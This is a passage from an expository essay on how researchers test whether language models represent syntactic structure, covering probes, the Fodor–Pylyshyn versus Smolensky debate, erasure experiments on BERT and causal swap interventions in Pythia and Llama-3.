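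The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probe learned from over 100,000 utterances. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that the probe is a measuring instrument and that its training data don't help the language model. They are right about the model, but the probe may still have learned some of the task itself. They acknowledge this, and so run the same probe on the embedding layer.

The last three rows show how much the result depends on the linear limit. The contextual states score 3.8 points higher than the embedding layer with the linear probe and 1.3 points higher with the recurrent classifier, which reads the whole sentence and can work out much of the context itself, even from random vectors. The linear probe is a sensible choice here because it can't combine words, so any use of context has to come from the model. That reason wouldn't justify the choice for a property that belongs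 to single words.

### Are linear probes special?

Researchers use linear probes partly because they are easy to train. The best argument for them, which Belinkov reports, is that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, whereas a more complex probe may infer features that the network ignores. Transformers give this view some support, because a decoder's last step is itself a linear probe with tokens as its labels. It multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. If the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", the difference between the scores for "rust" and "rusts" is a linear function of the final hidden state for "cabinet".

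Earlier layers also begin by multiplying hidden states by matrices, apart from a rescaling step. An attention head compares two positions by computing

(Qhᵢ) · (Khⱼ)

where Q and K are matrices that the model learned. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe has the same form. So, in part, does the structural probe, whose distance expands to

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = ‖Bhᵢ‖² + ‖Bhⱼ‖² − 2(Bhᵢ) · (Bhⱼ)

An attention head computes products like the last term but not the two squared lengths, so it could use the probe's distances exactly only if earlier layers had already computed those lengths.

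This makes linear and bilinear probes a reasonable guess about what the next component can read in one step. But a layer applies a non-linear function after multiplying by a matrix, and several such layers in a row can compute things that no linear probe could, such as whether a code number is odd or even. So when a linear probe fails at layer 5, the remaining layers may still be able to extract the information. A linear probe's success is also inconclusive, because the researcher picks the best matrix out of all possible ones, while the model has only the matrices it learned.

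Insisting on linear probes can also misdescribe a model. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped hidden states into clusters that each contain a single label and don't overlap with clusters of other labels. With 17 part-of-speech tags, this took 17 clusters for BERT, ELMo and the smaller RoBERTa, one per tag, so straight boundaries can separate the tags. It took 1,487 clusters for the larger RoBERTa, but a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of the words it was trained on, so very few words needed a non-linear boundary in this case.

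Another way to limit a probe is to build it from the model itself. Belinkov describes a probe by Cao, Sanh and Rush that learns which of the model's own weights to switch off, instead of adding a large classifier. It achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity than a non-linear probe. The functions available to the probe are then cut-down versions of the network, which is a less arbitrary family than one borrowed from statistics. But a researcher still uses labelled data to choose which weights to remove, and the resulting network is never used when the model runs normally.

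None of these limits follows from the meaning of "represents", but some are justified for a narrower claim. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was about a single linear map, so the restriction to a matrix is part of the hypothesis, which could have turned out false. When someone shortens the hypothesis to "BERT represents syntax", the claim no longer mentions the matrix, and the restriction becomes a convention.

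Choosing a limit on the probe by convention does little harm when other conventions give the same result. On part-of-speech tagging, trained ELMo layers beat untrained ones by linear accuracy, selectivity and description length, though the size of the advantage varies a lot. Other results depend on the choice of measure. The ranking of ELMo's two layers can reverse, and the parser beats the structural probe on one metric but loses on the other. To be more than a convention, a limit would have to match how the model's later layers use its hidden states, which a researcher can't find out by comparing probes.

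## Why does requiring an explicit symbolic tree rule models out?

Besides limiting the probe, one can make the test stricter by saying that a model represents a tree only if it contains one, with a separate symbol for each phrase and the symbols for smaller phrases inside those for larger ones. The best-known version of this requirement is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988).

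Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, and for what they called Classical models. In a Classical model, a complex representation has parts that are themselves representations, and its meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. The model's operations also depend on this structure, so a single rule can apply to every representation of the same form.

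Their example is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The expression "A&B" on the tape literally contains the expression "A". A network could make the same inference with a node labelled "A&B" whose activity excites a node labelled "A", but the first node does not contain the second. The labels are there only for the reader, so erasing them would not change how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the machine does.

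Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that spreading a representation over many units does not give it constituents. The units are parts of the pattern, but constituents must have meanings of their own. They wanted constituents to explain why human thought is systematic, meaning that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Someone who can think "Jo loves Sam" can also think "Sam loves Jo", which makes sense if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different places.

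### Looking for the noun phrase in a hidden state

A Classical parser could store the running example as a string of symbols, such as its bracketed phrase-structure tree. The noun phrase "the keys to the cabinet" is one stretch of this string, and "the cabinet" is a shorter stretch inside it. An agreement rule can use the brackets to locate the subject.

A decoder predicts the verb from its last hidden state for "cabinet", which might be a list of 4,096 numbers. The parts of this list are single numbers and groups of them, and no group is the noun phrase, with a smaller group inside it for "the cabinet". A probe may find that some combination of the numbers is high whenever the subject is plural, but being plural is a property of the phrase, not one of its constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn warn against confusing the features that encode a thing with its parts.

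One could look instead at the whole row of six hidden states, one for each token. The first five states cover a phrase and are part of the row, but so are the last two, which cover "cabinet rust", and that is not a phrase in this sentence. The typed sentence also contains both of these sequences of words.

The same conclusion holds for BERT, for a copy of BERT with random weights and for any later model that computes with lists of numbers, so on this reading the claim that a model represents the tree is trivially false. But the conclusion assumes that "part" means part of the list. Symbols may still exist at a higher level of description, as a tree does in the memory of a laptop running a parser, and Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can implement a Classical architecture.

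### A tree in a sum of vectors

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, set out to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn by showing how a vector can encode a structure. He defines a representation of a set of structures as any mapping from them to vectors, and calls it faithful if no two structures get the same vector and none gets the zero vector. This definition alone is hardly stricter than the liberal reading, since an arbitrary code would satisfy it. But Smolensky also gives a method for building the vectors so that the parts of a structure can be recovered from them.

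The method describes a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, in *roles*, such as subject. Each filler and each role gets a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives their tensor product, written f ⊗ r. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For the two-word sentence "Keys rust", let the fillers be keys = (1, 2) and rust = (3, −1), and the roles subject = (1, 1) and verb = (1, −1). Then:

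| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| keys ⊗ subject | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| rust ⊗ verb | (3, −3, −1, 1) |
| Sum, the vector for the sentence | (4, −2, 1, 3) |
| Average of each pair of entries | (1, 2), which is "keys" |
| Half the difference within each pair | (3, −1), which is "rust" |

The last two rows recover the subject and the verb exactly, using only a matrix for each. But the sentence vector does not contain either word's vector, since the 2 from "keys" and the −1 from "rust" appear nowhere in it. If "rust" were the subject and "keys" the verb, the sentence vector would be (4, 2, 1, −3). Adding the two word vectors without roles would give (4, 1) in both cases, so the sum would not show which word was the subject.

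Recovery is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors with two entries allow at most two independent roles. If we added an object with the role vector (1, 0), the average of the other two, reading out the subject would return the vector for "keys" plus half of the object's vector. Smolensky considers it an advantage that such errors grow gradually as a structure exceeds the network's capacity.

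The same operation also handles embedding. In the running sentence, "cabinet" modifies the subject, so its role can be a modifier role bound to the subject role. The vector for cabinet ⊗ modifier ⊗ subject has eight entries instead of four. With ten-entry role vectors, each further level of embedding would multiply the length by ten, so an exact encoding of a deep tree gets very large.

### Are recoverable parts enough?

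Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that such a vector has no Classical constituents. By their definition, which Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought*, one expression is a constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened." The vector (4, −2, 1, 3) can occur in a network without (1, 2) occurring anywhere, so "keys" is not a constituent of the sentence. They were willing to speak of constituents in an extended sense, but thought Smolensky had confused representing a structure with having one. The two are different, since a written sentence can represent a striped flag without having stripes.

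Their more serious objection is that if the parts are absent from these vectors, they can't cause anything, so operations on the vectors can't be sensitive to structure in the way Classical operations are.

The small example makes this less obvious. If we change the sign of the second and fourth entries, (4, −2, 1, 3) becomes (4, 2, 1, −3), which is the vector for the same words with their roles exchanged. The same change works for any two words, and the vector for either word never appears. Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that only the four numbers have any causal effect, and that the rule works only because someone chose convenient role vectors. But someone also had to design the machine with the tape, and only ink or voltage has any causal effect there. The remaining difference is that a symbol on the tape occupies its own stretch, while a symbol in the vector overlaps with others.

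Aydede says that Fodor and McLaughlin treat it as obvious that sensitivity to structure requires separate symbols, and never argue for it. He thinks that nobody yet knows whether it does, and that the answer doesn't affect what a language of thought is, because how a system stores its symbols is a matter of implementation. On this view, a network that met both of the 1988 conditions with overlapping vectors would be a new kind of Classical system. This helps Fodor and Pylyshyn in their dispute about the mind, since a successful network would not be a rival to their theory, but it also means that their theory gives no reason to require separate symbols in a language model.

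The dispute did not end in agreement. *On being systematically connectionist* lists several networks offered as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but reports no known case of a major defender of the Classical view conceding in print. Fodor (1997) was still arguing in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that "Smolensky's solution still doesn't work". On the other side, Guarini used Smolensky's method in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* to argue that a network can account for systematicity without implementing a Classical system.

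These writers wanted to know what kind of system the mind is. A claim about a trained language model raises a narrower question, and a hand-built vector already helps answer it by showing that a system of vectors can pass a test for recoverable parts. A model that fails such a test therefore does not fail merely because it consists of vectors.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, takes it as settled that networks can implement symbolic structure and asks whether they learn to. She considers it a distraction to ask whether the result would be "truly" symbolic. If a symbolic system and its neural counterpart make the same predictions about people, the answer makes no difference, and if their predictions differ, researchers can test them by experiment.

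For Pavlick, a compositional system has to use the same representation of "Jo" in "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo", and the same representations of the two roles. In an experiment by her group, networks learned made-up names for patterns of shapes. Each name depended on the shape, the layout and the type of line. Although nobody had trained the networks to separate these properties, they used the same combination of activations for a circle whatever the pattern's name, and the researchers could remove the information about shape at a layer without damaging the information about layout or line. This is evidence that training can produce reusable parts, but the patterns were much simpler than syntactic trees, with only three properties and no nesting. Pavlick also notes that a traditional symbolic system has to manipulate its symbols by abstract procedures, which researchers had studied much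 less.

This more lenient standard again requires a probe. Researchers don't know a trained model's role vectors in advance, so they have to fit them to data, which raises all the same questions about how powerful the fitted function may be.

### The critics in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

A standard can also be too high even if it doesn't involve symbols, such as one that requires a model to match a particular theory of grammar or parse sentences just as people do. Such demands came up in the debate over Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with 25 commentaries and their reply.

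Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* that the models are useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and analyse strings of words using vast amounts of data. Human language, they say, depends instead on a system in the mind that recursively generates hierarchical structures of thought. Their objection is to how the models work and what they learn from, so no experiment on a particular model could change their conclusion.

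Futrell and Mahowald reply that the conclusion can be false even if every part of the description is true. They call the mistake the "String Statistics Strawman", the inference that a system trained on strings can represent only the statistics of strings. A probabilistic context-free grammar is a counterexample to one step of this inference, because it is probabilistic and still assigns trees to sentences. Suppose such a grammar expands a noun phrase into a smaller noun phrase plus a prepositional phrase with probability 0.2, and into a determiner plus a noun with probability 0.8. The subject of the running sentence uses the first rule once and the second twice, so these choices contribute a factor of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 to the sentence's probability. This doesn't show that any transformer does something similar, and Futrell and Mahowald say that whether a given model does is an empirical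 matter.

In a commentary that Futrell and Mahowald quote in their reply, Elliot Murphy and his co-authors grant that language models capture statistical regularities but deny that they "infer grammar the way humans do". One of their tests asks a model to pretend that "glart" can refer both to a group of aliens and to the action of pleasing, and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked an unusually fanciful item. They were not sure how to answer it themselves, because the prompt leaves unclear whether the verb takes an object and whether its subject is the one who pleases. When they tried it on Claude Opus 4.6, the model gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended and added that the answer might change if the verb worked differently from English "please". They note that one prompt proves little, and the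 model may use quite different mechanisms to answer such a question than to write ordinary text.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, thinks both groups of critics are demanding that models conform to generative linguistics, and calls this standard "self-serving and unscientific". He may be a little unfair to them, since a critic can ask for hierarchical structure without asking for one theory's version of it. If a critic does require a particular theory's trees, the verdict will depend on the theory, and linguists disagree about which theory to prefer.

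Some commentators asked instead whether language models are good models of humans. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that models often learn "impossible" languages, whose rules are unlike those of any human language, as easily as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald dispute their account of the main experiment, in which Julie Kallini and colleagues found that every impossible variant was harder for models to learn than English. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, doubts that language models are good models of human cognition at any level, from the computation they perform to the hardware. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. But such aliens might still keep track of subjects and verbs in their own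 way. Resnik's argument is a reason not to treat a language model as a model of the mind, but it leaves open whether the language model represents syntax.

Futrell and Mahowald ask only for the kinds of structures linguists posit, and they call the way models embed them in a vector geometry "unexpected". Smolensky had already described discrete linguistic structures as embedded in a continuous system, so the unexpected part would be a network arriving at such an embedding by learning to predict words.

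Futrell and Mahowald support this standard with Daniel Dennett's notion of a "real pattern", a regularity that is useful for explanation even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese, for example, without ever having had the thought. This is a good reason not to insist on a separate symbol for each phrase. But if a useful pattern in behaviour were enough, any system that wrote good English would have syntactic structure, whatever its hidden states contained. Futrell and Mahowald do not go that far, since they also rely on probing and interventions.

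### Would people pass?

Some of these standards would also fail the only speakers whom everyone agrees have a grammar.

| Demand | Language models | Human speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate symbol for each phrase | Fail, if described as lists of numbers | Unknown |
| A circuit that computes the grammar exactly | Fail, according to Futrell and Mahowald | Fail, according to Futrell and Mahowald |
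| The right parse for every sentence | Fail | Fail |
| The intended answer to the "glart" question | At least one model passed | Many would probably fail |
| No ability to learn "impossible" languages as well as real ones | Disputed | Fail, on one experiment |

In the 2003 experiment in the last row, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught people real Italian rules and invented ones that no human language has. Futrell and Mahowald report that people learned the invented rules about as fast and as accurately as the real ones. However, brain imaging showed that activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, increased with learning only for the real rules. Critics can therefore reply that people learn the two kinds of rule in different ways, even though their scores are similar.

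Murphy and colleagues don't specify in their remark how many sentences a model must parse as people do. If it must parse all of them that way, hardly anything could pass. A model that parses each sentence as people do with probability 0.999, independently of the others, has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of parsing 10,000 sentences without a mistake. People would not do well either, because they misread sentences, and they say things like "the key to the cabinets are missing" often enough for psycholinguists to study the error. As Lupyan points out, children use language fluently before they can say whether a sentence is grammatical, so explicit judgement is a poor test of whether someone has a grammar.

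It is harder to tell whether people meet the demand for separate symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that the symbols of a Classical mind correspond to physical structures in the brain, and that the relation between a phrase and its parts corresponds to a physical relation between brain states. They inferred this from the systematicity of thought and had not located any such structure. A recording of the brain is also a long list of numbers, such as the firing rates of neurons, and no part of that list is obviously a noun phrase. A standard that rules out language models for this reason would therefore rule out people too.

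Fodor and Pylyshyn avoid this result for the brain by applying their requirement only to its representational states. The neurons can work in any way that implements the right operations on those states. If we treat a language model the same way, the question is whether some higher-level description of its hidden states, with phrases among its parts, correctly describes how the model computes its next word.

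## Does the model use the structure that can be decoded?

Training can leave information in the hidden states that no later layer uses, so a probe can succeed in decoding a property that doesn't affect the output. Researchers need interventions to tell whether a decodable property matters for the output.

### Information that nothing reads

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a particular linguistic property could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training data mix past and present tense, so they made a version containing only pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense. Tense therefore could not help separate the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on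 equally many pairs from the full mixture. They then trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences, and repeated the procedure for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

These are the probes' accuracies, in per cent, for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50.

| Property | Property varies in training | Property never varies |
|---|---|---|
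| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again almost the same in both conditions.

They also used an artificial language in which one string of letters "followed" from another if both began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" did not affect the answer, but a probe could detect whether a string contained one well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less of this information.

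A language model is a harder case, because it has to predict every kind of word, and knowing tense and number helps with some of them. So we can't call a property useless to the model in advance. We can instead ask whether the model's output depends on the property at a particular layer and word.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test this by deleting the property and measuring the damage. They first train a linear probe to predict, say, the part of speech of a word from its hidden state h. If the probe reads the property along a direction θ, they remove whatever h contains along it:

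h′ = h − (h·θ / ‖θ‖²) θ

The property may still be decodable along another direction, so they train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they let the model finish its prediction from what is left of the representation.

Removing any directions could hurt performance, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. They used BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 entries, and removed each property from the last layer. For the table, BERT had to guess a hidden word, as in training. Before any removal, it guessed 57.0% of words correctly on the text used for the first three rows and 57.7% on the text used for the others.

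| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

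The clearest evidence that the model uses the property is in the row for the 12 parts of speech, where deleting it lowered accuracy by over 23 points, compared with about two for random deletion. The drop was mostly in function words. BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

Phrase boundaries come close to being information that can be decoded from BERT but that BERT doesn't use. A probe identifies the start of a phrase with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by less than a percentage point. The removal even helped slightly when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries by the last layer. Their tests on earlier layers are consistent with this, since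 removing information about where phrases end did the most harm at layer 6.

Of these properties, dependency labels are the closest to a syntactic tree, and the method fails on them. Each round removes one direction per label, so twenty rounds with 41 labels would remove more directions than the hidden state has entries. Almost nothing was left, and deleting random directions did exactly the same damage. Elazar and colleagues conclude from the version of the test with visible words that BERT needs dependency information. But in that version accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1% after the targeted removal and to 12.3% after the random one, so most of the loss was not specific to dependencies.

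The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find. Later layers sometimes recovered a property that the researchers had deleted, presumably from traces the linear probes had missed.

### Erasing the number of the subject

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied the same deletion to a task that BERT can't solve without the deleted property. They took Linzen's agreement sentences from Wikipedia, hid the verb, erased grammatical number from one word at one layer, and checked whether BERT still preferred the right verb form. In the running example, they would erase it at either "keys" or the hidden verb's position.

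| Layer | Accuracy lost, number erased at the noun (points) | Accuracy lost, number erased at the verb's position (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 27 to 32 | 0 to 4 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Above the input layer, removing as many random directions never cost more than one point.

A linear probe could recover the noun's number almost perfectly from all of these layers, but from layer 9 on, erasing it at the noun had no effect on the verb prediction. This is inevitable at the last layer, because BERT predicts the verb only from the state at the verb's own position. At layers 9 to 11 it reflects what the model learned, since later attention could still have carried the number from the noun to the verb, but the prediction evidently didn't depend on this. So BERT uses the number stored at the noun at layer 3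 but not at layer 10, even though a probe can decode it from both.

At layer 8, erasing number in either place did little harm, probably because some of the words between the noun and the verb also held it. Lasri and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun over a range of layers, and by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to the noun. So most of the information reaches the verb through the words in between.

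They also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and in verbs. Removing the directions fitted to verbs from the noun's representation had no effect on agreement, so finding a direction for number in verbs does not show that BERT uses the same direction for subjects.

Erasure shows the effect of removing information from a model, but not what the model would have done if that information had a different value. If BERT's accuracy drops after erasure, the model may be guessing or relying on the nearest noun instead.

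### Giving "keys" the number of "key"

Swapping in a hidden state from another sentence allows a more specific prediction. Suppose a decoder has read "The keys to the cabinet" and prefers "rust" to "rusts" as the next word. The experimenter runs it on a *source* sentence, "The key to the cabinet", and stores the hidden state for "key" at some layer. The experimenter then reruns the model on the original, or *base*, sentence, replaces the state for "keys" at that layer with the stored state, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model takes the subject's number from that state, it should now prefer "rusts", even though the input still contains "keys".

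Some versions of this experiment can't fail. Overwriting the state before the first layer is equivalent to typing a different word, so any model that handles agreement will switch its prediction. Overwriting the last layer's state for "cabinet" replaces the vector from which the model computes its prediction, so the model returns the prediction for the source sentence. We can learn where the model keeps grammatical number at each stage only by overwriting states in the layers in between.

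A full swap also moves everything else in the state. To move only the number, one picks a direction a of length 1 and exchanges the two states' values along it:

b* = b + (s·a − b·a) a

where b is the state for "keys" and s the state for "key". Suppose, with invented numbers, that b = (2, 1), s = (1, −2) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Along a, "keys" has the value 2 and "key" has −1. The new state is (2, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4). Its value along a is now −1, as for "key", and at right angles to a it is unchanged.

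The result is usually a change in odds. If the model gave "rust" a probability of 0.08 and "rusts" 0.02 before the swap, and 0.02 and 0.06 after it, the odds moved from 4 to 1 in favour of "rust" to 3 to 1 in favour of "rusts". That is a factor of 12, and the natural logarithm of 12 is about 2.5. An effect below the logarithm of 4, about 1.4, would have weakened the preference for "rust" without reversing it. (In practice experimenters use verbs like "is" and "are", since a model may split "rusts" into "rust" and "s".)

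The direction a can come from a linear probe. *Distributed alignment search*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, instead learns it from the effect of the swap. It starts from a random direction, performs the swap on many pairs of sentences, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to make the verb of the source sentence more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. The method can also learn a subspace of several directions, but the studies of syntax below use one.

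### CausalGym and the strength of the search

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared ways of finding the direction on 29 grammatical tasks, using the Pythia models, decoders with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One task has the same form as the running example ("The guards behind the managers are"). For each task, layer and position, they fitted directions on 400 examples and tested them on 100 others. The numbers below are for the largest model, averaged over tasks.

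| Source of the direction | Effect of the swap (log odds) | Effect after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two groups' average states | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For the control, they replaced the two correct continuations with "dog" and "give" and refitted everything. No grammatical mechanism leads from a plural subject to "give", but distributed alignment search could usually find a direction that produced it, and roughly three quarters of its advantage on the real tasks also appeared on the control. The search even found effects in a model with newly initialized random weights. Subtracting the control scores raised the probe's score, because its swaps sometimes moved the arbitrary words the wrong way. After this correction the probe's directions were as good or better,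 so in these models a good share of what probes find does influence the output.

In the detailed results, one task tests whether the model treats "ever" as a possible continuation of "No consultant … has". The smallest Pythia model gets it right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Swapping a whole hidden state between the two sentences barely changes its preference (0.10), but swapping a single learned direction changes it much more (5.50).

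Swapping part of the state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it because the resulting mixture may be a state that the model never enters. Suppose that a state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in every sentence, although later layers would switch to a singular verb if it fell to −1. Swapping in the whole state from a singular sentence turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0), and the verb stays plural. If the search instead finds the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), the formula above turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), and the verb becomes singular. The experiment appears to succeed, but in normal operation the model doesn't use the first number, and the second never varies.

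Checking that a full swap also works is therefore useful. It does work in the 31-million-parameter Pythia on agreement across a prepositional phrase, where the full swap has an effect of 3.31, compared with 3.28 for the probe's direction, 3.62 for the learned direction and 0.02 for a random direction. At least for the running example's grammar, one direction seems to carry nearly everything in the state that matters for the choice of verb.

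Restricting the search to one direction also keeps the test from succeeding regardless of the network. A theorem shows that the test succeeds for almost any network if the alignment map, the function that picks out what to swap, can be any function.

### One direction, several constructions

Another safeguard is to test whether a direction transfers to sentences unlike those it was trained on, since one that merely depends on a quirk of its training sentences shouldn't. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses this test to study sentences in which a phrase stands away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. The sentence can end there, whereas "I know that the man liked" needs an object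 such as "him".

They took seven constructions of this kind, including questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). They used distributed alignment search to learn a direction that makes the model expect a gap in one construction, then used that direction for swaps in the others. If the model had a separate mechanism for each construction, the swaps should fail in the others. The controls were subject–verb agreement, which involves a similar distance between words but no gap, and pairs of transitive and intransitive verbs, which have the same possible continuations as the gap sentences.

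The main results are for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions behaved similarly. In single-clause sentences, transfer to the other constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position. This is better evidence of abstract structure than a swap within one construction would be, since "who" and "the boy" share little except their role.

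The sharing was only partial. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were animate or both inanimate, a distinction that the usual grammatical account of these constructions does not need. Relative clauses were the most frequent construction in the corpus that Boguraev and colleagues used for their estimates, yet they transferred little to the rest. A direction learned on single-clause sentences worked up to the first verb of a two-clause sentence, such as "I know who the man said the boy liked", then lost most of its effect and recovered only towards the second verb. The extra clause should make no difference under a grammar with a single rule for gaps.

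Boguraev and colleagues leave open whether this means the models follow a rule with some noise or the constructions are fuzzy for people too. They used sentences built from English templates, which probably make any regular mechanism look more consistent than it would in natural text.

### One feature in many languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical concepts that languages share. They studied two eight-billion-parameter decoders, Llama-3, whose training text is mostly English, and Aya-23, which was designed for 23 languages. At the middle layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, called a feature, stands for something a person can recognize, such as "plural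 noun".

For each language and each concept, such as gender, number or tense, they trained a linear probe and found the 32 features with the most influence on its answer. Up to half of these were the same across languages. When they removed from Llama-3 all the features that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%. Removing only the quarter of these features that mattered in the most languages lowered it to 64%.

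These figures are evidence about what the probes rely on. They don't show that Llama-3 uses the features, because the test doesn't measure the text the model produces. So Brinkmann and colleagues ran a second experiment on translation between English, French, German and Turkish. While the model translated, they set one feature, such as "past tense", to an unusual value and checked whether the translation changed accordingly.

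Changing a single feature was often enough to flip the tense, number or gender of a translation, and it rarely changed the other two. For some concepts, though, changing one feature often failed to have the intended effect. Some features that strongly influenced the probe had little influence on the text the model generated, so the gap between decoding and use also appears in a model much larger than BERT.

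The researchers achieved these successes by setting each feature to a multiple of the highest value they had recorded for it, trying several multiples and keeping the one that worked best. At such settings, the model sometimes repeated the same word endlessly. An intervention that pushes a state far outside its normal range can show that the later layers respond to a direction, but not whether they do so at the values that occur in ordinary text. Swapping values between two real sentences is safer, because each value along the direction has at least occurred in a real sentence.

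### From one feature to a tree

Suppose the swap works as well on the running example as it does for Pythia, and giving "keys" the number of "key" turns "rust" into "rusts". A probe shows only that the number can be decoded from the state for "keys". The swap would also show that the model's choice of verb depends on the number in that state. It could easily have left the verb unchanged, as it did for the noun at layer 10 of BERT.

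The swap sets one yes-or-no value, but picking out one of the 1,296 undirected trees for six words takes more than ten such values. Controlling the subject's number involves only a small part of what a tree records and does not require the model to represent the rest.

A model can pass this test without identifying the subject. On "The keys to the cabinet rust", it could remember the number of the first noun and make the verb agree with that. The same method would pass every subject–verb task in CausalGym, because the subject is the first noun in all of them. A sentence like "Near the keys the cabinet rusts" would distinguish this method from tracking the subject. If the model tracks the subject, the verb should change with the number of "cabinet" and not with the number of "keys".

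To test whether the model uses a syntactic tree, an experimenter would have to change a link in it. One could alter the hidden states until the structural probe attaches "rust" to "cabinet", without changing the number of either noun, and see whether the model then prefers "rusts". If it did, its choice of verb form would depend on the geometry that the probe measures. The change should also affect anything else that depends on that link, such as what the model treats as rusting in the text that follows. Arora and colleagues and Boguraev and colleagues tested one grammatical contrast at a time, so their results, though some are strong, don't show whether the model uses a tree.

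## Can the test of use be passed trivially?

The studies of syntax that used swaps exchanged the values of two hidden states along one direction. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, doesn't require a direction and lets a researcher recode the hidden states before swapping anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any recoding is allowed, almost any network passes the test.

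### What a network has to do to pass

In causal abstraction, an algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A short algorithm for subject-verb agreement computes one intermediate variable from the sentence, the subject's grammatical number N, and chooses "rust" if N is plural and "rusts" if N is singular. Intervening on the algorithm means setting N to the value it has for another sentence.

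To intervene on a network in the same way, a researcher needs an alignment map φ, which rewrites the hidden states at a layer as a new list of equally many numbers. The map must be one-to-one, so that the researcher can also translate back. The researcher reserves one or more entries of the new list for N, and a swap then takes three steps:

1. Translate the states of the base sentence and of the source sentence with φ.
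2. Replace the base's entries for N with the source's.
3. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the remaining layers finish.

If φ is a rotation and N has a single entry, this is the swap along one direction.

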